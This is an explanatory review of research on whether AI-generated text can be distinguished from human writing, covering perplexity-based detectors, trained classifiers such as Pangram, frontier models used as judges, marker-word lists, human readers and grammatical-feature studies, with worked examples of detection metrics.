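# Can AI-generated text be told from human writing by its structure or its content, and can detection serve as a safeguard?

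## What could separate machine writing from human writing?

AI-generated text is writing produced by a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It now appears in student essays, company blogs, fiction and the press, usually without a label. *SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) cites academic estimates that models contributed to roughly 9 percent of American newspaper articles and as many as 24 percent of company press releases. A detector is any system that judges whether a person or a model wrote a text. These judgments already have consequences. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette withdrew a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, after an analysis flagged it as roughly 78 percent AI-generated. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) describes the case as the first of its kind for a commercially published novel.

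Most detectors can examine only the finished text. Whether they can work, and for how long, depends on what distinguishes machine text from human text.

### How a language model writes

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. After "The ferry to the", "island" might get a high probability and "because" almost none. The software picks one token, usually one of the most probable, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

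A language model can plan ahead even though it writes word by word. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, researchers traced the computations inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming verse. They found that it chose possible rhyme words before writing a line, then wrote the line to end with one of them, although they had guessed that it did little planning. A model's habits can therefore be in what it plans to say as well as in its choice of words.

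Many of those habits come from a later stage of training. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, imitates the whole range of its sources. It makes a poor assistant because it may well answer a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers. They also have people compare pairs of answers, then adjust the model toward the kind those people prefer.

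Training on human feedback can turn a faint preference among raters into a strong habit in the model. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and assistant versions of a small Llama model continue almost 10,000 medical abstracts. The word "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the assistant's. They then showed paid readers pairs of abstracts in which one version contained more of the words the assistant overused. Readers chose that version in 52.4 percent of 4,039 judgments. This is barely above chance, and the two Llama versions differ in other ways besides human feedback, so the experiment makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how much of the habit it explains.

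OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows more clearly how a training reward can create a writing habit. The company had trained its models to offer a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it later audited, the reward for that style tended to be higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than for answers to the same problem that did not. The personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to answers given without the personality, and OpenAI found many mentions of the creatures in the examples it had used to train a later model.

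Some patterns in machine writing are in its content, such as recurring names and settings. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models using minimal prompts such as "Write a story." Of these stories, 88.3 percent contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias," "keeper" and "lighthouse," and more than half had a lighthouse. The name Elias was about 900 times as frequent as in contemporary novels. Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source in one model, OLMo 3, because its training data is public. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its later training contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0 percent among the example answers, 8.0 percent in the preference stage and 10.9 percent in the reinforcement stage. This suggests that the pattern comes from the later training, but nobody has yet explained why so few stories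 had so much influence.

Raters' tastes may also account for the tidiness of machine text. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) attributes the models' frequent use of headers, lists and neat organization to evaluators who score such answers highly, and *Verbalized Sampling* identifies a more general bias toward familiar text. Sentence construction also seems to have become less varied. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, found less variety in newer assistant models than in older base models, although the two groups also differed in size, maker and prompt. Such narrowing is common, but *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that output can also be more varied than the human text it is meant to match, depending on the model and the data.

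### Four layers of a text

"Nuanced" is a word, while a lighthouse keeper is part of a story's content, and a detector could catch one and miss the other. It helps to separate four layers:

- **Surface vocabulary** is the particular words, phrases and punctuation a text uses.
- **Grammatical patterns** are sentence-level regularities, such as clause types and sequences of parts of speech, that one can count without regard to topic.
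- **Arrangement** is which parts a text has, what role each plays and in what order they come.
- **Substance** is the particular claims, events, examples and details.

The table takes an invented paragraph and changes one layer at a time, starting afresh from the original in each row.

| What changes | The paragraph |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | The ferry to the island stopped running in March. The engine had cracked, and the council would not pay for a new one. Two families moved to the mainland. My aunt bought a rowing boat. |
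| Surface vocabulary | The boat to the isle ceased operating in March. The motor had fractured, and the authority would not fund a new one. Two households relocated to the mainland. My aunt purchased a rowing skiff. |
| Grammatical patterns | The ferry to the island stopped running in March, its engine having cracked and the council refusing to pay for a new one, with two families moving to the mainland and my aunt buying a rowing boat. |
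| Arrangement | My aunt bought a rowing boat. Two families moved to the mainland. The ferry to the island stopped running in March. The engine had cracked, and the council would not pay for a new one. |
| Substance | The ferry to the island stopped running one day. The times had changed, and the world would not wait for a small place. Some people adapted to the change. One woman found a new purpose. |

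The arrangement row has exactly the same sentences as the original in a different order, so the aunt's purchase is puzzling until the reader learns in the third sentence that the ferry has stopped. The substance row keeps the sequence of event, cause, consequence and response, and nearly the same grammar, but it leaves out the cracked engine, the council and the rowing boat, so it could describe almost any island.

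That last row also shows why the layers are hard to separate, since changing the claims meant changing the words too. A researcher who wants to know whether content alone distinguishes machine writing must first find a way to control for wording. Arrangement and substance can also change together. A closing moral about how fragile small communities are, for example, would add both a new part and a new claim to the paragraph. Many studies measure mixed choices of this kind, called discourse features here, such as jumps in time or a thesis that returns at the end.

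Researchers use the word "structure" for different layers of a text, which causes much confusion in this field. Gude and colleagues use "syntactic structures" to mean the ways phrases combine into sentences, which is grammar. Madler uses "structural" for the points a text makes, their order, the evidence for them and the voice that presents them, so the term covers much of the content as well as its arrangement. Russell and colleagues list sentence structure among the stylistic signals they want to set aside, and study plot, character and the handling of time as narrative structure. One study can therefore report that structure identifies machine text and another that it hardly helps, and both can be right, because one counted plot decisions and the other counted only the order of a text's parts.

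### Who had the ideas, and who wrote the words

The four layers fall into two groups, ideas (substance and arrangement) and prose (vocabulary and grammar). *IDEALENS* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a study of a detector for machine-made ideas, defines a document's ideas as what its author decided to say, including its organization, and its prose as the words used to say it. This distinction builds on a 1981 model of composition by the writing researchers Linda Flower and John Hayes, which separates planning a text from translating the plan into words.

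The division between planning and wording is open to dispute as an account of how the mind works. Hayes later stopped treating planning as a separate process in his own model, in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*. But detection requires only that we can describe what a finished text says separately from how it is worded, as people do when they summarize an article in their own words.

Since ideas and prose can each come from a person or a model, there are four cases. The example here is a student essay.

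| | Human prose | AI prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Human ideas** | The student plans and writes the essay. | The student works out the argument in notes, and a model turns them into an essay. |
| **AI ideas** | A model supplies an outline, and the student writes from it in their own words. | A model plans and writes the essay. |

The two mixed cases matter because rules about AI use often depend on them. In August 2026 the detector Pangram labeled a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI." The *Journal*'s opinion editor defended the piece by saying the argument was Druckenmiller's own, which amounts to a claim of human ideas in AI prose. According to Rajendhran and colleagues, the editor offered no chat logs or other evidence from the writing process. A detector that responds only to wording cannot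 support or refute such a defense.

It is not always clear whether a person or a model wrote a document's prose or supplied its ideas. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, however light the edit. In one of their datasets, the lightest edit changes a median of 2 percent of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only when the editing passes a threshold. Labeling a lightly edited essay as human can therefore be correct under Pangram's definition and wrong under the paper's. Ideas are even harder to assign when a person and a model have developed them together in a long conversation.

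In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) cautions that three claims need different evidence: that a text resembles machine writing, that a model produced it, and that a particular student wrote it under exam conditions. The first concerns the text, the second its history, and the third a person. A detector's score bears most directly on the first.

### How to score a detector

Suppose a detector is tested on 100 human texts and 500 AI texts, and it flags 10 of the human texts and 480 of the AI texts as AI-generated. Its detection rate, or sensitivity, is the share of AI texts it flags, which is 480 out of 500, or 96 percent. Its false positive rate is the share of human texts it flags, which is 10 out of 100, or 10 percent. The chance that a flagged text is AI-generated depends on both rates and on how common AI text is where the detector is used.

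Actual studies use lopsided test sets. To compare human and AI writing on the same subject, researchers often infer a prompt from a human text and give it to a model, which returns a "mirror text". Russell and colleagues did this with five models for each of 10,272 human stories, and Madler did it with five models for each of 2,250 company blog posts, so five of every six texts in both collections are AI-generated.

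Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is misleading on a collection of 500 AI texts and 100 human ones. A program that always answers "AI" detects every AI text and wrongly flags every human one, yet its accuracy is 500 out of 600, or 83.3 percent.

Macro-F1 guards against this. For each class, F1 combines two shares: how many of the texts that the detector put in the class belong there (precision), and how many of the texts that belong there it found (recall). The combination is a harmonic mean,

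F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which stays low if either share is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for human texts and the F1 for AI texts, whatever the size of the two classes. The program that always answers "AI" earns an F1 of 90.9 percent on AI texts and zero on human texts, because it finds none of them, so its macro-F1 is 45.5 percent. The detector in the example earns 97.0 and 85.7, for a macro-F1 of 91.3 percent against a plain accuracy of 95. Even the lower figure sounds comfortable for a tool that accuses one human author in ten, which is why the false positive rate has to stand beside it.

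Most detectors produce a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a text counts as AI-generated. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more AI-generated ones. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

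A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch no AI text at a low false positive rate. If 2 percent of human texts score higher than every AI text, and every AI text scores higher than the other 98 percent of human texts, the AUROC is 0.98. But keeping the false positive rate to 1 percent requires a threshold above all the AI texts, so the detector catches none of them. Many studies therefore fix the false positive rate first and report the detection rate at that threshold. Rajendhran and colleagues, for example, set their thresholds to flag about 1 percent of a separate set of human documents.

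Unequal numbers of documents are also a problem when there are four cases of authorship instead of two classes. Desai and colleagues compute accuracy within each case and average the four results, so a small case counts as much as a large one. This keeps the larger cases from dominating, but it gives each document in a small case more influence. Their examples of AI ideas in human prose come from only 50 stories, so misclassifying one story changes the four-case average by half a percentage point.

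## How well do detectors that read the full text work?

A detector that reads the full text can use any difference between human and machine writing, from word choice to plot. Its accuracy therefore shows how recognizable machine text is overall, but not which of the four layers makes it recognizable. Older detectors measure how predictable a text is, and commercial ones such as Pangram learn from labeled examples. In 2026, asking a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of the day) who wrote the text became a simpler method that worked as well as these detectors.

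### Measuring how predictable a text is

A language model mostly picks probable tokens, so its text should have low surprise when another language model scores it. A token's surprise is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. A token with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, one with 1/4 carries 2 bits, and one with 1/16 carries 4. Four tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16 carry 8 bits in total, an average of 2 bits each. Perplexity is 2 raised to that average. Here it is 4, the same as if there had been four equally likely tokens at every step.

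The simplest detector flags any text with low perplexity, meaning text whose words a language model can easily predict. But predictability depends on the subject as well as the author. A person's instructions for boiling an egg may be very predictable, while a chatbot's story about a capybara who studies astrophysics may not be.

DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets around this by comparing a text with slightly altered copies of itself. As Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, explain, model-generated text tends to lie at a local peak of the model's probability. Almost any small change then makes it less probable, whereas a change to a person's sentence may make it more or less so. The program replaces a few short spans of the text at random, repeats this many times and computes

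score = log p(original) − average log p(altered copies),

where p is the probability the model gives to the whole passage. In bits, this is the average surprise of the copies minus the surprise of the original. Suppose a machine-written passage carries 40 bits and four altered copies carry 46, 45, 48 and 45. The copies average 46, so the score is 6. A human passage might carry 60 bits and its copies 61, 58, 62 and 59. These average 60, so the score is 0. The method is slow because the model must evaluate every copy, and it works best with the probabilities of the very model that wrote the text, which companies rarely provide in full.

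Binoculars, which Hans and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no altered copies. It uses two related models, A and B, and computes

score = (A's average surprise at the actual tokens) / (B's average surprise at the tokens A expects).

The denominator estimates how surprising a machine's continuation would be at each point in the text. For example, if A gives "island" and "mainland" a probability of 1/2 each, while B gives them 1/4 and 1/2, the surprise under B is 2 bits for "island" and 1 bit for "mainland." The expected surprise is therefore 1.5 bits. The program averages the expected surprise over every position. The invented figures below show why the division helps.

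| Passage | Surprise at the text | Expected surprise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on ferries | 2.0 bits | 2.5 bits | 0.8 |
| Person on ferries | 3.0 bits | 2.5 bits | 1.2 |
| Chatbot on the capybara | 3.6 bits | 4.5 bits | 0.8 |

A perplexity threshold would rank the capybara story as the most human of the three. The ratio gives both chatbot passages the same low score.

Likelihood methods no longer perform best. Baidya and colleagues tested perplexity detectors built on small, old models, using answers by ChatGPT and Mistral-7B and human answers of similar length. The detectors reached an AUROC of about 0.91. Classifiers trained on the same kind of data reached at least 0.994, although all of them did worse on a different dataset. The commercial detector GPTZero still relies on perplexity, along with "burstiness," the variation in surprise across a text, according to the research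 organization Epoch AI.

### Training a classifier

A trained classifier usually starts as a language model. Developers change its output so that it classifies a text as human or AI instead of predicting the next token, then train it on labeled texts until its classifications match the labels. They don't specify which features it should use, so it will use whatever separates the two groups. If the human texts are news reports and the AI texts are essays, it may learn to tell news from essays.

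Pangram reduces this risk by pairing human texts with AI-generated mirror texts of similar topic and length. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, combine this pairing with hard negative mining. They train a first version of the model, run it over a very large collection of human writing and pick out the texts it wrongly flags. They then add these texts and their AI mirrors to the training set and repeat the process. Pangram says its original data could not raise the model's accuracy from 99 percent to 99.999 percent. A model that is already right about 99 in 100 human texts learns little from more random ones, so the company searches for the rare texts the model gets wrong.

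Labeling a text simply as human or AI doesn't work when a person wrote it and a model edited it. *Introducing Pangram 3.2* (Thai, 2026) describes EditLens, the design used in Pangram's later versions. To build its training data, developers have a model edit human texts under various instructions, then label each result with its measured distance from the original. The classifier learns to estimate the extent of AI editing from the finished text alone. Pangram 3.1 sorts these estimates into four grades: fully human, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted and fully AI-generated. The company also paraphrases, translates and crops training texts to make the classifier harder to fool, and sets it up so that a false positive is five times less likely than a missed AI text.

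For the newest generation, *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041 percent, a miss rate of 0.3396 percent and an AUROC of 0.9916. These figures cannot all come from the same test, because a detector that catches 99.66 percent of AI texts and flags almost no human ones must have an AUROC of at least 0.996. According to *Pangram 4 review*, an article by the software vendor eesel AI, the false positive rate comes from a million samples of English web text, the miss rate from 519,993 texts by 26 models, and the AUROC from a separate collection of Pangram's own. The best-known claim, one false accusation in about 24,000 documents, is therefore a result for English web pages and may not hold for school essays or other languages.

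Outside tests have also found very few false positives, though on much smaller samples. Epoch AI ran Pangram on 495 human passages, divided equally among blogs, fiction and scientific writing, and Pangram flagged none. A true rate of up to about 0.6 percent could plausibly produce that result, so the test is evidence that false positives are rare, but it is too small to confirm a rate of one in 24,000. Jabarian and Imas also found Pangram highly accurate in 2025.

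These figures do not cover every kind of text. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that Pangram excludes AI translations and reference lists from the intended scope of version 4.1, and warns that extracting text from a PDF can introduce errors. In 2024, Pangram's founders, Emi and Spero, strongly discouraged using their classifier as the sole basis for judging academic misconduct.

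### Asking a frontier model

In May 2026 a writer whose story had appeared in the magazine *Granta* was accused of using AI. *Granta* asked Claude whether AI had written the story, and was widely mocked for it. The writer was later cleared of misconduct, and the story won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The mockery had some basis in earlier research by Baidya and colleagues, who prompted GPT-4o-mini to spot text by Mistral-7B. It reached an AUROC of 0.909, well behind trained classifiers.

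Desai and colleagues argue that *Granta* was only a few months early. They gave 72 models, released between July 2024 and November 2026, the same prompt and one document at a time. The models had no web access and no samples of anyone's writing. Each model had to list the features it noticed, quote them, weigh them and then estimate, from 0 to 1, how much of the prose an AI had produced. The researchers counted an estimate of 0.5 or more as a verdict of "AI."

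On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy on prose increased from 55 percent for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 75 percent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 94 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. These are averages over the four cases of authorship, so guessing would score 50 percent. Prompting explains little of the increase. In a separate test, GPT-6.1 Sol judged 88.3 percent of texts correctly with a bare question and 89.8 percent with the full prompt.

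Ten of the models also classified a larger collection of 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including student essays, peer reviews, news and fiction. The table compares some of these models with Pangram 4.1 and ProseLens, a classifier that Rajendhran and colleagues trained. The "AI-edited" column covers documents that present human ideas in AI prose.

| Detector | Fully AI texts caught | AI-edited texts caught | False positive rate, English human texts |
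|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 83.3% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | 82.4% | 0.10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 81.3% | 0.01% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | not scored | 0.00% |
| ProseLens | 93.9% | 45.7% | 0.03% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.4% | 62.5% | 2.15% |

The best general-purpose models match a specialized detector on texts that a model wrote from start to finish. They do worse on edited texts, partly because the benchmark counts even the lightest polish as AI editing. Desai and colleagues left Pangram out of the comparison on edited texts because its threshold for AI editing differs from theirs, so its results exclude the category where the frontier models did worst.

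The false positive rates come from 9,687 human texts. Pangram flagged none and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one, a difference too small to rank them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a low-cost model with downloadable weights, flagged about 200, so such low rates apply to the strongest models, not to chatbots in general.

Desai and colleagues excluded 2,002 texts labeled human from this count, including everything not in English, because some might be machine translations or contain AI-written summaries. Their figures for the full set of 11,689 human texts imply that GPT-6.1 Sol flagged about 5 percent of the excluded texts and Gemini 4 Carbon roughly 2 percent. Many of those flags may be correct if machines translated the texts, but if people wrote them, the error rate outside clean English prose is far higher than the table shows.

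Another concern is that a model may have been trained on the documents in public benchmarks. To test this, Desai and colleagues assembled 200 stories that people had published or models had generated after the training cutoffs of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. On prose, Claude Opus 5.5 was 98.7 percent accurate and GPT-6.1 Sol was 96.5 percent accurate, 0.5 and 1.6 points below their results on older fiction. The strongest models also did not depend on dates. When every year mentioned in 190 documents was changed to 2026, their verdicts on prose changed no more often than when they classified the same text twice.

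A further check used 1,000 American news articles and op-eds from November 10 and 11, 2026, published after every model in the test was released. No one knew for certain who had written them, so the check treated Pangram's labels (188 AI and 812 human) as correct. Claude Fable 5.2 agreed with Pangram on 97.6 percent of the articles and Gemini 4 Carbon on 95.5 percent. A program that always answered "human" would have agreed on 81.2 percent, so these rates are less impressive than they look. Carbon flagged only 78.2 percent of the articles that Pangram labeled AI, compared with 97.3 percent of the known AI texts in the benchmarks. Either Carbon missed about 40 AI articles or Pangram mislabeled some human ones, and the test cannot show which.

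Detectors have disagreed about news articles before. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports a comparison of an older version of Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labeled AI. GPTZero labeled 108 of those 500 human, and it flagged 10 of the 500 that Pangram had labeled human. The news check by Desai and colleagues therefore measures agreement with one detector, not accuracy. One of the paper's authors, Bradley Emi, is Pangram's co-founder and chief technology officer, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The finding that general-purpose models can match Pangram does little to promote his company, and a September 2026 evaluation by Vals AI also found two such models competitive with commercial detectors. But his involvement is a reason to want a test on news articles whose authorship has been independently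 verified.

Asking a frontier model is also cheaper. Desai and colleagues put the cost of judging 1,000 documents at $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram 4.1, at standard prices. The model's output also includes reasons and quoted passages, which a teacher or editor may find more persuasive than a score. But even when the verdict is correct and the reasons are convincing, they may not be what produced it. Across 2,854 documents, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reached the same verdict on prose 97 percent of the time, but their overlap on which evidence decided it was only 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1.

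### Looking for marker words

Anyone can look for telltale words without software. The best-known evidence for them comes from Kobak and colleagues, who estimated how often each word would have appeared in medical abstracts if earlier trends had continued, and called the surplus its excess. Schmalz and Tack (2025) recount in *Can GPTZero's AI Vocabulary Distinguish Between LLM-Generated and Student-Written Essays?* that usually rare words such as "delve" and "intricacies" became much more common after chatbots arrived. New subject matter can hardly explain the rise of "delve" in the way that a new disease could explain a surge in its own name.

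Excess vocabulary shows that a whole literature has changed, but it can't identify who or what wrote any one abstract. Suppose a word used to appear in 10 of every 100,000 abstracts and now appears in 60. The excess of 50 is strong evidence of a change. But 10 of the 60 abstracts would have used the word anyway, so treating it as proof of AI use would wrongly accuse one in six authors whose abstracts contain it.

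In October 2024, GPTZero published a list of the 50 words and phrases most overrepresented in AI text, based on 3.3 million documents, and soon expanded it to 100. Schmalz and Tack tested the versions published through March 2025 on 3,000 essays, 1,000 each by students, ChatGPT and Claude. Only 98 of the 245 distinct terms appeared in any of the essays. "Left an indelible mark," which ranked eighth on one list, appeared nine times.

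They then trained simple classifiers that could see only the listed terms. The best result was on ChatGPT's essays, from a classifier that checked whether each term was present but not how often. It caught 58.8 percent of the AI essays, and its precision of 88.2 percent implies that it also flagged about 8 percent of the students' essays. On Claude's essays, performance was close to random. Classifiers that could use every word in the essays did much better than those restricted to the lists of famous phrases, so other words also helped to identify AI essays.

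The lists also changed quickly. GPTZero published three versions in the six months that Schmalz and Tack examined, one with 50 terms and two with about 100. Since the combined list has 245 terms, almost none can have appeared in more than one version. Some of the turnover may come from changes in how GPTZero chose its terms, but a fixed list would still become outdated. A list built mostly from one company's model may miss words that another's overuses, and each new round of training can add more, as happened with "goblins" in OpenAI's models. Once a list is public, writers can delete its words or tell the model to avoid them, and people may pick up the same words from what they read.

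### What human readers can do

Research on human readers seems contradictory. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid readers to judge whether 300 nonfiction articles were written by humans or AI and to explain their decisions. Five readers who frequently used AI writing tools misjudged only one article by majority vote. They noticed familiar AI vocabulary, as well as formality, originality and clarity. Readers who seldom used such tools did little better than chance.

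A 2026 Villanova University study, published by Cambridge University Press, tested readers on three short stories by human authors and three AI versions based on them. It had 1,682 participants, according to the Chinese newspaper 新京报 in *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026). Mehrotra (2026) reports in *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* that readers struggled to tell the two kinds apart and often rated the AI stories higher until they learned who had written them.

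The most important difference between the studies is probably the readers' experience with AI. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer chose their successful readers because those readers often used AI for writing, and the less experienced readers in their study failed much as the Villanova participants did. Skill in reading doesn't seem to be enough without knowledge of what current models tend to write. Schmalz and Tack cite several studies in which even experienced teachers had trouble telling student essays from AI ones.

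Voting also widened the gap, because it removes the occasional mistakes of skilled readers but does little for people who are nearly guessing. If five readers were each right 90 percent of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 99 percent of the time, compared with only about 54 percent if each reader were right 52 percent of the time.

The texts also differed, because the AI stories in the Villanova study started from human ones and may have inherited plots and details that a model would not have chosen by itself. The study used only three AI stories, so unusually good or bad ones could have shaped the result. It supports the conclusion that most readers could not reliably recognize these particular stories, which is narrower than the dpa (2026) headline, "People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI." Readers with long experience of AI fiction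 might have done better, as the frequent users did with nonfiction.

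## Does grammar give machine text away when vocabulary is set aside?

Grammar distinguishes machine text from human text, at least for the assistant models that researchers have studied most. A classifier that counts mainly grammatical features can be right more than 90% of the time when trained on the same models and similar genres. It does much worse on unfamiliar material, and some of the features it counts also depend on the text's content. Grammar still matters because a writer can delete "delve" in seconds but has to rewrite sentences to change how they are constructed.

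### Counting grammatical features

Much of this research uses a list of features that the linguist Douglas Biber published in 1988 to describe how English varies between situations such as conversation and academic writing. Software labels the grammar of each sentence and counts how often each feature occurs, usually per 1,000 words.

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, used 66 of these features to compare human writing with that of six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Llama 3. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words each from 12,000 human texts, which covered academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and television scripts. They asked each model to continue the first passage, then compared its continuation with the second. After they removed refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 texts had a continuation from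 every model. A second collection, built the same way from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, added 9,615 texts.

The human and machine passages therefore share a genre, a topic and an opening, and each model has a sample of the author's style to imitate. The assistant models still used present participial clauses at two to five times the human rate and nominalizations at 1.5 to 2 times. The table gives the figures for GPT-4o, with invented examples.

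| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | *Fearing a storm*, the captain turned back. | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | *That the ferry had stopped* surprised nobody. | 2.6 times |
| Nominalization (a noun made from a verb or adjective) | The *cancellation* surprised nobody. | 2.1 times |
| Phrasal coordination | *Wind and rain* delayed the crossing. | 1.9 times |
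| Passive with no agent named | The ferry *was canceled*. | About half |

The overused features tend to pack more information into each sentence. "The council canceled the ferry" is a complete sentence, but "the council's cancellation of the ferry" is only a noun phrase, so the sentence containing it can make another claim.

The researchers then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to assign each passage to one of the seven sources. It was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for guessing. Most of its errors confused a larger and a smaller version of the same model. It labeled 4.2 percent of the machine passages as human and 9.8 percent of the human passages as machine-written. Distinguishing human text from a single model's text was typically 93 to 98 percent accurate, even when the classifier was trained on one collection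 and tested on the other.

This is strong evidence of a difference in style, but the method would make a poor detector because it wrongly flags almost one human passage in ten, far more than the best full-text detectors do. The 66 features also include average word length and hedges such as "almost," so vocabulary contributes something to the result.

### Finding repeated sentence patterns

Biber chose his features in advance. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, instead searched for whatever patterns recur in a collection. Their software first replaces every word with its part of speech. Here is an invented sentence from a film review:

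| The | film | is | a | quiet | and | tender | story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| determiner | noun | present-tense verb | determiner | adjective | conjunction | adjective | noun |

The software then slides a window along the labels. With a window of six labels, the example sentence gives three sequences, starting at "The," "film" and "is." The third is verb, determiner, adjective, conjunction, adjective, noun. The words "creates a unique and intense viewing," from a film summary by the model OLMo-7B, have the same sequence, although the two phrases share only "a" and "and."

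Finally, the software counts each sequence across the whole collection and keeps the 100 most common, which Shaib and colleagues call syntactic templates. The sequence in the example appeared 103 times in 500 of OLMo's summaries.

On average, 95 percent of the models' film summaries contained at least one template of six labels, compared with 38 percent of the human texts. Part of this gap comes from length, because a longer summary has more chances to contain a template. GPT-4o used about as many templates per word as the people who wrote the reference summaries (0.041 against 0.040). Llama-3-70B used almost four times as many per word, so length does not explain its result.

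The gap also depends on the genre. Medical reviewers follow a formula, so their sentences repeat too. Templates appeared in 83.3 percent of human-written reviews of medical evidence, compared with an average of 88.3 percent for the models. Only two of the nine models used more templates per word than people did, and GPT-4o used less than a quarter as many. Shaib and colleagues don't propose templates as a way to detect AI text, and finding the templates a source repeats requires a large collection of its text.

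### Why assistants differ from base models

The two Llama 3 base models used most of Biber's features at close to human rates, but their assistant versions did not. If the texts chosen for the original training had caused the dense, noun-heavy style, the base models should have shown it too. Reinhart and colleagues therefore attribute the style to the assistants' later training, which they call instruction tuning.

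There are reasons to be careful with this inference. The base models received only the human passage, while the assistants also received an instruction to continue it in the same style, as Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing*. The task was also to continue a text, which may have favored the base models. The base models were also not indistinguishable from people. A simple classifier that weighed each feature separately identified them with about 75 percent accuracy, and the random forest did better by using combinations of features. The comparison covered one company's models, and the research team wanted to study more before settling the role of instruction tuning, according to Johndrow, in *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*

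Later studies support the inference with more models. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, had 16 models continue British texts and measured how far each continuation moved from the original author's style. The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human texts, with an average shift about as large as the normal difference between the first and second halves of a human text. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares base and assistant models given matching openings, and also reports that the later training moved the text away from human style.

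Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, offer a possible reason. Developers now train models heavily on mathematics and code, where a correct answer earns a reward whether or not a person can read it easily. If there is also pressure to save tokens, a model may learn to choose the shorter of two equivalent constructions. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning a model with a penalty for length. The model learned to prefer shorter constructions, and the preference spread to constructions that had not appeared in that training. The experiment shows that such pressure can change a model's grammar, but it can't show that this happened in commercial models.

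The research on templates seems to point the other way, though both findings can be true. Shaib and colleagues found 75 percent of OLMo's templates among the most common sequences in a sample of its original training data, compared with 34 percent of other sequences chosen at random. OLMo had learned the templates by its first saved checkpoint, long before it became an assistant. Original training may supply a pattern, and later training may make the model use it more often. Shaib and colleagues measured the rate of templates only in models that had already had later training, so their results cannot show whether that training increased it.

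### Do the patterns hold in newer models?

Several newer open models still overuse present participial clauses and nominalizations, the two best-known habits. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, tested seven assistants from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Apertus families on conversation, academic writing, news, how-to articles and fiction. Every model overused both features in every genre, except the Qwen models in fiction. Showing a model up to three human examples didn't bring its grammar within the normal range of human variation. Size did not determine the result either, since small Qwen models were closer to human grammar than a much larger Llama model in conversation, fiction and news.

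For the most capable models, the best evidence comes from Clark and colleagues, who studied nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They counted constructions that slow readers down. All nine models more often gave inanimate subjects verbs that normally need a living subject, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." In conversation, most of them also stacked more nouns together and more often left out the optional "that" in phrases such as "the house the contractors built." These results show that new models have grammatical habits, but the researchers did not count participial clauses or nominalizations, so they did not establish whether the new models share GPT-4o's habits.

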